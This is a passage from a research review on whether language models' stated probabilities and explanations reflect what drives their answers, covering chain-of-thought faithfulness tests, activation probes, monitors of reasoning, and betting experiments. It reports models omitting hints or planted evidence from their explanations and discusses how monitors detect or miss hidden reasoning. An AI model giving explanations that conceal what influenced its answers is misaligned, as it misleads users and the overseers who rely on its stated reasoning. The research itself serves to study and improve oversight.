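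Eikema and colleagues built their training targets from the model's own samples, so they didn't need the answer key that Cacioli used to count right answers. They generated ten answers to each question, measured how consistent each answer was with the others, and added a matching phrase, such as "likely" for a consistency of 55% to 70%. They then trained the model on the hedged answers. On PopQA, this raised OLMo2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, on the scale where 0.5 means no relation between wording and consistency. Without this training, asking the model to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

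Some of the resulting answers sound odd. For example, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. This is still more informative than the untrained model's unhedged statement that Bruce Beresford directed the film. Eikema and colleagues say their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong, since it changes how the model words its answers but mostly not the answers themselves.

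Li, Shung and Stadie instead train confidence to follow the evidence in the prompt. They argue that calibration alone is too weak, because a model could give every version of a medical case the same confidence, equal to its average success on that case, and be perfectly calibrated while ignoring which test results it had seen. Their method, SuffiCE, gives a model the same problem with different pieces of evidence missing and samples ten answers to each version. It then trains the model to predict its success rate before answering.

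The method does not use a stated number. The model chooses between a token for answering now and a token for seeking more information, and its confidence is

P(answer) / (P(answer) + P(seek)).

The researchers prefer this approach because, when a model states 80%, it is unclear whether to trust that figure or the probability that the model assigned to printing it. They train the probability of the answer token to be a good measure of success, so they don't have to assume that untrained token probabilities are credences.

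Across three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6, SuffiCE cut the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same confidence measure before training, and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16. On questions that required three linked facts from three paragraphs, the model succeeded 6% of the time when given just the first two paragraphs. Training lowered its confidence in these cases from 0.71 to 0.16.

In another case, a newborn had a blocked bowel. Given the history and an X-ray, Qwen3.5-9B reached the right diagnosis in 40% of its attempts, and its confidence under SuffiCE was 0.51. Adding a biopsy result that settled the diagnosis raised the success rate to 100% and the confidence to 0.97. Before training, the model's confidence was at least 0.99 with or without the biopsy result.

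In one of their last experiments, they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Kimi K2.6's success from the question and evidence alone, without showing it Kimi's answers. By Brier score, Qwen's predictions were at least as good as Kimi's own. Qwen had no access to Kimi's activations, so it must have judged how hard the questions were for a model like Kimi. Kimi could be doing the same when it predicts its own success. Accurate confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model is reporting on its own internal state, and interventions like those of Kumaran and colleagues are a better way to test whether it is.

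## Whether rationales and cited evidence explain the estimate

A model usually gives reasons along with its estimate. A *rationale*, meaning any reasons a model gives before or after its answer, can be sensible and well sourced without describing what led to the answer. Researchers call a rationale *faithful* to the degree that it reports what influenced the answer. Readers tend to assume that the stated reasons produced the estimate, and many researchers do too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model.

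### Reasons before and after the number

Kauk told the models to reply with only a set of labeled fields, starting with the probability and ending with an explanation of up to 150 words. If a model answers without reasoning first, it writes the number before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the number. The number can still influence the explanation, because it is already in the context when the model writes the explanation.

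The explanation might still be accurate. The computation that produced the number could also shape the explanation, just as people who answer on instinct can sometimes say correctly what swayed them. But a model could write the same text if it were only composing a plausible defense of 10%. To test for this, an evaluator could change the stated 10% to 40% and let the model continue. If it defended 40% just as fluently, its explanation of the original estimate would be weak evidence of how it reached 10%.

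This argument covers only part of the survey. Of the 649 combinations of model and setting that Kauk analyzed, 184 involved no reasoning. In the others, the model could write a chain of thought before the number, and that text could have influenced it. Kauk analyzed the explanations but not the chains of thought. Also, 419 of the 3,220 valid replies had other text around the fields, despite the instruction, and any text before the number could have influenced it too.

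### Cited, relevant and influential sources

In the hospital example, removing the audit changed the estimate far more than removing the news story, which made almost no difference. A rationale that cited the news story and never mentioned the audit would therefore misrepresent which source affected the estimate.

A reader can see from the text whether a rationale cites a source, and an expert could judge, without running the model, whether that source is relevant to the question. Whether the source influenced the estimate depends on what the model would have said without it. To compare citation with influence, an evaluator can remove a cited source in one run and an uncited source in another, then check how much the estimate changes in each.

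| Source removed | Estimate moves | Estimate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | The citation reflects a real influence | The source may have been redundant, rejected or irrelevant to the answer |
| Uncited | The rationale left out an influence | The omission was accurate |

The second row is easy to neglect because a reader who checks only the sources in the rationale won't find influences that the rationale leaves out.

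Irrelevant material can also affect a model's answers and stated confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science questions with various kinds of evidence. A passage about an unrelated subject lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 53% and its average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.71. Other passages contained the right answer but no good reason to accept it, such as one in which a discussion merely "evoked thoughts of" mitochondria. These evidently influenced GPT-3.5's answers, since its accuracy rose to 85%, but its stated confidence hardly changed.

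Some of the explanations in Kauk's survey mentioned surveys or experts, but we can't tell from those mentions, or from their absence in the other explanations, whether published estimates influenced the numbers.

### Planting a clue

Early tests of faithfulness used cues that the researchers controlled. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the final answers, but the chains of thought did not mention it.

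Anthropic used a related test in 2025. Researchers gave a model a question that was too hard for it, along with a clue that revealed the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored option A. If the model answered correctly, it had presumably used the clue, so the researchers checked whether it disclosed this in its reasoning. METR, an AI evaluation organization, repeated the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) and reproduced Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was unfaithful. METR also pointed out a flaw in the test. Because the questions were multiple choice, a model could guess correctly without using the clue and so have nothing to disclose.

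In a newer test of 12 reasoning models, *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user reads. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0%. These figures are approximate because the researchers searched for keywords such as "professor", which a model can use without saying that the hint swayed it. Even so, an evaluator who sees only the final explanation may miss an influence that the chain of thought reveals.

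*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, so results from one model or task may not carry over to others. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's answers and explanations can change between identical runs, so one run isn't enough to tell whether an explanation is faithful.

Developers don't yet test in a consistent way whether a model's rationale explains its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends three kinds of test. Planting cues can reveal explanations made up after the fact, altering the reasoning can show whether the answer depends on it, and paraphrasing the reasoning can expose information hidden in its wording. According to the paper, Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness evaluations, but no leading developer reports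 a full set.

### Removing and planting news articles

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026) tests the rationales behind forecasts. Goodfire, a company that develops methods for interpreting AI models, led the work with Eternis, which built the forecasting models. Goodfire's AI research platform ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the results. Goodfire has an interest in showing that activations reveal more than text does, so independent replication would be especially useful.

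Most of the experiments used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained to make forecasts. It reads several news articles, reasons, and gives a short answer, such as the court where a hearing will take place. It also states the probability that its answer is right.

When the researchers removed an article, they measured how much both the reasoning and the stated probability changed. For the reasoning, they averaged two text similarity scores, one based on shared words and one on matching sequences of characters. They counted the reasoning as changed only if removing the article altered it more than rerunning the original prompt did.

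Of the 460 removals that moved the probability by more than 5 points, 107 (23%) left the reasoning unchanged by this measure. Across all 1,303 removals, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in reasoning was only 0.22. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the removals by either change gives the same order, and 0 would mean that the two rankings are unrelated.

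The 23% measures concealed influence only indirectly. Similarity scores can miss a small but important edit, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely". The researchers also recorded whether the reasoning cited the removed article, but they didn't use that information to calculate the 23%. The figure could also include cases where the probability moved only by chance and the article had no influence to disclose.

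In a second experiment, the researchers added a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to the evidence for each of 489 questions. A Claude model then judged whether the reasoning cited it. The results fell into four groups:

- on 81.2% of questions, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it
- on 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it
- on 2.5%, or 12 questions, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it
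- on the rest, it did neither.

The 12 undisclosed cases are 2.9% of the questions on which the forecaster adopted the false evidence. A question counted as disclosed if any of three answers cited the article. Of the individual answers that adopted the evidence, 3.8% did not mention it.

The disclosure rates of 23% for planted articles and 2.9% for real ones are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the forecaster is eight times as open about planted articles. The researchers warn that the rates have different denominators. The tests also differed, since the second experiment counted a citation as disclosure, while the first required a measurable change in the wording.

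The planted articles also show that a citation is a poor guide to the quality of a forecast. The forecaster adopted false evidence on about 84% of the questions, and its reasoning usually showed the source. The rationales were therefore often faithful about where the evidence came from, even though that evidence made the forecasts worse.

### A "lie detector" that follows the forecast

The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the forecaster's activations whether its answer would prove correct. They compared the probe's readings before and after each change to the evidence. Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, larger shifts in the reading tended to accompany larger shifts in the stated probability (rank correlation 0.57). The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time.

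The probe's 0.57 is higher than the 0.22 for the reasoning text, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 0.57 includes the planted articles, while the 0.22 covers only the removals. In the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed, the probe's reading still moved by an average of 6.5 points, in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

The probe tracks shifts in a forecast, not lying, although the researchers call it a "lie detector". Whether a model is lying depends on what it believes, which the experiment doesn't establish. The agreement between the probe and the stated probability is also less surprising than the name suggests, since both estimate whether the same answer is right. The method compares two runs with different evidence, so it can't show that a single rationale is deceptive.

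A related probe gave better calibrated confidence than the forecaster's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. But it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. Probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, separated them about as well. Much of the information about whether a forecast would be right was therefore available before the model wrote its rationale.

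### Forcing an early answer

To see how much the reasoning added, the researchers tested a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They inserted an empty reasoning section after the prompt, which forced the model to answer at once. The forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often when it could reason on 67% of questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% of questions in two sets from other sources.

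The stated confidence hardly depended on the reasoning either. On the main test set, the rank correlation between confidence in the forced answers and confidence in the ordinary answers was 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the ordinary answer was correct only 4% of the time and was the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The researchers conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. The results support this for many questions, but a third of the answers on the main test set differed with and without reasoning. Some of those mismatches would occur even between two batches of ordinary runs, so the match rate should be compared with the rate between such batches. Matching answers also don't prove that the model ignored its reasoning when it had some. A person might guess a sum correctly and then work it out on paper,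 and the second answer would still depend on the working.

Kauk's survey gives a similar impression, since models on average stated about the same risk at every reasoning setting. A long chain of thought before a 10% estimate therefore doesn't show that the model worked out the figure in that chain of thought. However, reasoning could have raised some models' estimates and lowered others' by amounts that canceled out in the average.

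### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, March 2026) studied how early a model settles on an answer. It also came mainly from Goodfire and shares two authors with the forecaster study, so the two studies are not fully independent. It tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

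The researchers cut off each chain of thought at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point. They made the model answer immediately. They also gave the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the answer the model had settled on or indicated that it couldn't tell.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify the answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. They measured it by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the two rose together. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the monitor still lagged behind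 the probe on hard questions.

For example, on a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe put more than 90% on one option before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. But on a question about Python 3, the probe first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2. When the reasoning reached the difference between the two versions, both the text and the probe's reading switched to another answer.

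Developers mainly reward reasoning models for correct final answers, so training does little to encourage a model to stop early or state that it already has an answer. Boppana and colleagues make much the same point when they say that these models are not cooperative speakers. This explanation is simpler than the one "performative" suggests, which is that the model is putting on a show. The monitor's task was also harder than the probe's, because the probe had been trained on examples of the model's final answers. A probe might also detect a strong initial leaning that the model could still have abandoned.

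The researchers also looked at moments when a model appeared to change its mind. According to the abstract, these occurred "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe showed large shifts. The detailed results for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux are weaker. Such moments made up 4.5% of steps in most responses, but still 2.0% in those where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. In some tests the text changed course after the probe's reading shifted, in others before it, and in others with no clear pattern. A phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but it doesn't show when the model changed its answer.

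### Removing what the answer and the reasoning share

A model's chain of thought might draw on the same considerations as its immediate answer, even if the model can answer without reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026), using five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts.

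Each model answered a question once directly and once after reasoning. The researchers kept the cases where both answers agreed and identified the features that were active both times, just as the model was about to answer. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured

Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | shared features removed).

A large Δp means the direct answer depended on features that the reasoning run also used. Removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect, so the shared features mattered.

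The amount of overlap between the two runs only weakly predicted how much the shared features affected the answer. Δp was only 8% more likely to be above its median when the overlap was above its median. A rationale can therefore involve the same concepts as an answer even when those concepts have little effect on the answer. In a case study, some features with a large effect also had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

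A large Δp does not show whether the text reports what influenced the answer, though Wang and colleagues treat it as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a model immediately decides that a hospital is safe because of its backups, then writes a rationale about backups to justify that decision. The two runs would share features that matter, and Δp would be high, even though the rationale came too late to affect the decision. The researchers also kept only cases where the two answers agreed, which left out the questions on which reasoning changed the answer.

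### Explanations that predict behavior

A rationale can be useful even if it didn't produce the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They argue that tests based on planted cues or reasoning errors become less informative as models improve, because better models make fewer of the mistakes those tests detect.

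They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. They varied at random whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Five other models then predicted the first model's judgment on a similar case that differed in one or two details, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

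NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the share of correct predictions and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they eliminate 9 of the 30 points of error, for a score of 0.30.

Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations helped for every model. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain information about it that other models lack. Using chains of thought instead of explanations led to the same conclusion.

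The share of explanations that misled every predictor ranged from about 6% for the best models to 15% for the smallest. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle could not explain both choices.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to Kauk's survey, where most models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe. If that reason matters to the estimate, a model told to assume that humans will keep control should give a much lower figure. If the estimate stayed at 10%, the stated reason would explain little about it, whether the model wrote the reason before or after the estimate.

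### When the reasoning has to be written down

Planted clues are often so simple that a model can use them without writing out its reasoning. METR therefore repeated the clue test with 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which took several steps to decipher. It also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers were difficult to guess. For each clue, METR estimated how often the model could work out the answer without a chain of thought.

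METR used a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, and a relaxed one, which requires only that it show every major step in working the clue out. For example, if the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model that claims to have seen the multiplication in a dream and then adds 16 and 7 meets only the relaxed standard.

Models often failed the strict standard, even on complex clues. But among 21,272 runs in which the model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. METR also gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the output, but not the clue, and had it judge whether the model had used one. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% of the runs that used a clue even when the clue was simple enough to use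 without reasoning.

So unfaithful text can still be very informative, at least under these conditions. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, and used an unnatural prompt to make them rely on the clues. The results held up when METR made modest attempts to get the models to disguise their reasoning, but that is not evidence about a model trained to hide it. A more capable model might also work out in its activations what these models had to write down. For instance, Boppana and colleagues found that answers to easy questions were available earlier in larger models.

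The detector also had an advantage over a reader of forecasts, because a correct answer to a very hard math problem looks suspicious when the work needed to solve it is missing. An estimate of 10% requires no particular work, so the reader has no such sign that a model took the figure from a published survey and then wrote three paragraphs about loss of control.

METR's argument therefore applies best to estimates that a model has to calculate, such as one that multiplies several uncertain factors. In the coin-toss experiments, for example, models that miscounted the tosses in their reasoning based their answers on the wrong totals. An evaluator can check whether an estimate depends on the written reasoning by changing one figure partway through the chain of thought and letting the model finish. If the estimate changes as the arithmetic requires, the model is using its written reasoning,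 but if the estimate stays the same, it probably came from somewhere else.

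## Inferring belief from choices and bets

An evaluator can test whether a model acts on its stated probability by offering it choices where the best option depends on that probability, as economists do with people. A rationale, by contrast, only adds more text about the estimate.

Suppose a bet gains r points if an event occurs and loses 1 point if it doesn't. For an agent with credence p, the expected gain is

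p × r − (1 − p),

which is positive when p > 1 / (r + 1). A *risk-neutral* agent cares only about the expected gain, so it accepts the bet when its credence is above this threshold and declines when it is below. With a credence of 15%, it would choose as follows.

| Gain if the event occurs (r) | Threshold | Expected gain at 15% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | Decline |
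| 9 | 10% | 0.50 | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | 2.00 | Accept |

An observer who saw the agent decline at r = 4 and accept at r = 9 could only place its credence between 10% and 20%. That range fits a stated estimate of 15%, but it would fit 11% or 19% equally well.

### When the choices don't fit the number

Suppose instead that a model states 15% but accepts only the bet with r = 19. A risk-neutral agent would do this if its credence were between 5% and 10%, so the evaluator might suspect that the model had overstated its estimate. But a model whose credence really was 15% would make the same four choices if it weighed losses twice as heavily as gains. It would accept a bet only if its credence exceeded 2 / (r + 2), which is 18.2% at r = 9 and 9.5% at r = 19. A model that had misread the loss as 2 points would also make these choices.

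Offering the model the other side of the bet can help distinguish a low credence from loss aversion. In this version, the model gains 1 point if the event doesn't occur and loses 5 if it does. A risk-neutral agent with a credence of 8% expects to gain 0.92 − 0.08 × 5 = 0.52 points, so it accepts. An agent that has a credence of 15% and counts losses double values the bet at 0.85 − 2 × 0.15 × 5 = −0.65, so it declines. To distinguish loss aversion from a misreading, the evaluator could ask the model to restate the payoffs.

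A model may care no more about points than about money, so its choices also depend on how well it follows an instruction to pursue points.

### Sixteen answers about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number per case could account for a model's answers to many different prompts. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease
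- whether a particular player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- whether one version of a social science experiment would produce a higher average result than another.

Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked for a rating of how likely the event was or a choice among five probability ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these asked only for the decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 each implied a probability threshold. For a threshold of 20%, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability was at least 20%, another said that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, and a third offered a bet with r = 4. The other three values of r in the table above had the same three kinds of prompt.

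They then assumed that each case has a single hidden value z, between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. The stated probability varies randomly around z. The chance of a "yes" to decision prompt j rises with z according to

logit P(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The positive number β_j controls how sharply the choice depends on z. Together, α_j and β_j determine the switching point, which is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If the switching point is 20% and β_j is 4, the model says yes about 20% of the time when z is 15%, and about 90% of the time when z is 30%.

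The equations allow for random variation in each answer, but a single value of z has to explain everything that a model's 16 answers about a case have in common. If the answers were unrelated, or depended on several different beliefs, one value would predict them badly.

To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on some cases and applied them to others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured success mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order (0.5 is chance). The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while weaker models scored much lower. One hidden value was enough, since adding a second or using more flexible curves made almost no difference.

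In a harder test, the researchers excluded one way of presenting the choice, such as bets, when fitting the equations, and then predicted the choices presented that way. They also held out entire domains. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate, even when both the presentation and the domain were new. This is good evidence that the equations capture something general about how these models choose.

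### What one stated probability recovers

Evaluators usually can't ask 16 questions about everything, so Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on the stated probability alone with predictions based on all the other answers. They counted only the concordance above chance, which is 0.50. For example, if the full set of answers gave 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. The actual figure was over 90% for the best models but considerably lower for weak models, so weak models' stated probabilities are a poorer guide to what they will choose.

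The stated number also depended on the reasoning a model happened to generate. In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the researchers sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation within a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning.

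An evaluator who compares an estimate from one conversation with a bet from another may find a mismatch even if both are sincere, because the model's reasoning might have led it to 12% in the first conversation and 18% in the second.

### How much of the agreement is built in

Smolin and Wilder define the scale of z so that the stated probability equals z on average, so the two agree partly by definition. If a model always stated half of what it believed, it would say 20% when it believed 40%, and the equations would set z near 20%. Concordance would not reveal the problem, because halving every figure leaves the cases in the same order.

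The switching points could reveal such a distortion. This model would accept a bet with a 33.3% threshold whenever its real credence was above 33.3%, so it would appear to switch when z was about 16.7%. Smolin and Wilder plotted these points for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, switched close to the thresholds implied by the prompts, which counts against a large, consistent distortion. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and their switching points depended on how the prompt presented the choice. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect risk aversion.

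Choices that perfectly matched the stated estimates could still depend on them, because every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. A model deciding whether to screen a patient could write "about 15%" in its reasoning and compare that with the threshold. Its decision would then show that it can apply a number it has just stated, and a model that misstated its belief the same way every time would pass this test. Decisions made without written reasoning would be more independent evidence, though weaker models might then choose badly.

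The model might also be responding to the same surface features in each prompt. It might have learned that words such as "elderly" and "hypertension" go with both high numbers and recommendations to screen. One score based on those words could then predict all 16 answers. The tests on new domains are evidence against the model having a separate habit for each prompt, but not against it having a general tendency to turn cues into answers. An interpretationist might still count that tendency as a belief, but Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

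### Decisions that contain extra information

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026), an earlier version of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues looked for patterns of choice that would rule out the stated probability as the belief behind them. Suppose a model puts the risk of heart disease at 20% for each of 100 patients but diagnoses it in 30 of them. If the 20% reflects all the information the model used to judge who was ill, those 30 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 70. If they are more likely to have it, the decisions drew on information about the patients that the stated probability left out.

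This test doesn't require the evaluator to know how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, and it allows for risk aversion. It was applied to four medical tasks, using GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and all 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict version. The severity of the failures was measured by how much knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision once the stated probability was known. The improvement was under 1% in some combinations and about 23% in the worst, DeepSeek R1 on children with fever.

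A model can fail this check without hiding what it knows. Suppose it believes the probability is 17% for one patient and 23% for another, but rounds both to 20%. If it acts on the unrounded figures, its decisions will contain information that the stated numbers lack. Random variation in the stated numbers has the same effect. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check on z, which pools many answers, and found only small violations for highly capable models. This is consistent with much of the problem coming from reliance on a single report, although they had inferred z partly from the decisions they were checking.

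In a second test, Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model became more likely to diagnose a disease as the probability it stated for that disease rose. When the model had to choose between yes and no, they found no significant violations of this pattern in 15 of the 16 combinations. They found more violations when the model could also decline to make a diagnosis.

Passing these tests would not prove that a stated probability is a belief. The paper gives the example of an agent that chooses at random and also states random probabilities. It passes the first test because its choices contain no extra information about the patients, but it isn't acting on the probabilities it states.

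### Betting against a stated estimate

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models about open questions on Metaculus, then showed them the market-implied probabilities and asked them to bet. A bet was consistent if it was on the side that was underpriced according to the model's own estimate. No model bet consistently more than 79% of the time in any condition tested, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases.

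Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of "yes" and the market price implies 75%. The model should bet on "no", even though it thinks "yes" is more likely, because by its estimate "yes" is overpriced. A model that always bet on the outcome it thought more likely would wrongly choose "yes", even if it had reported its belief accurately. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly in artificial settings such as a fair coin toss, but a fair coin would not reveal this mistake, because neither side is more likely.

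The models also saw the market's figure only when they were asked to bet, and the prompt described the market as fair. A sensible forecaster might take the figure as evidence. If the market was at 75%, a model that moved its estimate from 60% to 70% would have reason to bet less, but "no" would still be the better side. A model that moved all the way to 75% would have no reason to prefer either side. Asking for a new estimate after showing the market's figure would show how much of the mismatch came from a change of mind.

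The bets were fairly stable. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximizing expected money to one that rewards more cautious bets, the directions of the bets under the two goals correlated at about 85% to 90%. So the models were not betting at random, and some consistent rule other than the intended one may explain many of their choices.

The researchers also tested whether models stand by their confident answers when a user says those answers are wrong. A score of 1 means that a model is always more likely to keep an answer it is more confident in, and −1 means the reverse. For Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the same behavior scored very differently depending on how the researchers measured confidence. The score was −0.89 when they used token probabilities and 0.64 when they used repeated samples.

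Bets can also expose contradictions between a model's stated probabilities, even if the model makes no choices. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a stock will rise by more than 5%, but a 35% chance that it will rise by more than 10%. If tickets paying $1 for each outcome traded at those prices, someone could buy the first for 30 cents and sell the second for 35. Whenever the second ticket pays out, so does the first, so the trader makes at least 5 cents whatever happens. Such a set of trades is called a *Dutch book*. A model whose probabilities conflict in this way can't act consistently on all of them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) computed the largest guaranteed profit from models' forecasts about stock returns and found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in the prompt could increase tenfold.

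### When payoffs change the estimate

A choice is a poor guide to an earlier estimate if offering the choice changes the estimate. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separated this problem from mistakes in applying the payoffs. They used six small models, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, and 200 cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a student has failed every course, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. The threshold is therefore

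100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%.

The researchers first asked the models for the probability of the event five times, with no mention of decisions or costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply, so a difference between conversations can't explain the contradictions.

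The costs also changed the stated probabilities. After allowing for random variation, the shift was equivalent to 16 to 24 percentage points. If a model estimates a student's dropout risk at 30% but raises the estimate to 50% when told that a dropout is expensive, a decision based on 50% doesn't reveal whether the 30% was sincere. Stronger models' estimates may shift less. In the medical study, telling GPT-5 with high reasoning that a different scoring rule would apply moved its estimates by 6 to 7 points, less than they varied across repeats of the same prompt. Llama 4 Scout's estimates moved by about 22 points.

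Asking the six small models to reason first helped the better ones, and three then contradicted their own stated probability in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The researchers also trained the models on replies that combined their original estimate with the decision it implied. Models trained to write out the calculation did best, and the three stronger ones misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases when the prompt framed the choice in a familiar way. They did worse with unfamiliar kinds of payoff.

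This training can make a model's numbers and decisions agree without changing the evidence about whether it had a belief to begin with. The model learns a procedure that it could also apply to a number copied from a survey.

Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with irrelevant details. The decision threshold depends on both costs, so the correct response is to identify what is missing instead of deciding. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what information they had in only 11% to 43% of cases. Evaluators should be careful with decisions where the prompt doesn't specify the costs, because a model may choose anyway, based on assumed costs that they can't see.

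### Changing confidence to see if the choice changes

The evidence so far shows how well estimates and choices match, but not whether one causes the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question or abstain. This study is separate from Kumaran's work on how models compute the confidence they state.

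In one study, four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured each model's confidence in two ways, by rescaling its token probabilities to match accuracy on other questions and by asking it to rate its own answers. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain, and GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence from the first round was the best predictor of when it would abstain, well ahead of measures of question difficulty and topic, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

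The researchers then steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, which showed that these activations affect whether the model abstains. It abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% when they pushed the activations as far as possible toward low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them toward high confidence.

It is less clear that the steering direction represents a belief about being right. Kumaran and colleagues found it by comparing cases where the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining with cases where it favored one only slightly. Part of the direction may therefore represent a readiness to answer, which would affect abstention almost by definition. Steering along a direction found in the first round, before the model could abstain, would be a stronger test.

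The models' self-ratings were worse than their token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but in all four models they helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the token probabilities. A model's stated confidence can therefore help an evaluator predict its behavior better than token probabilities alone would, even when it is a less accurate guide to whether the answer is right.

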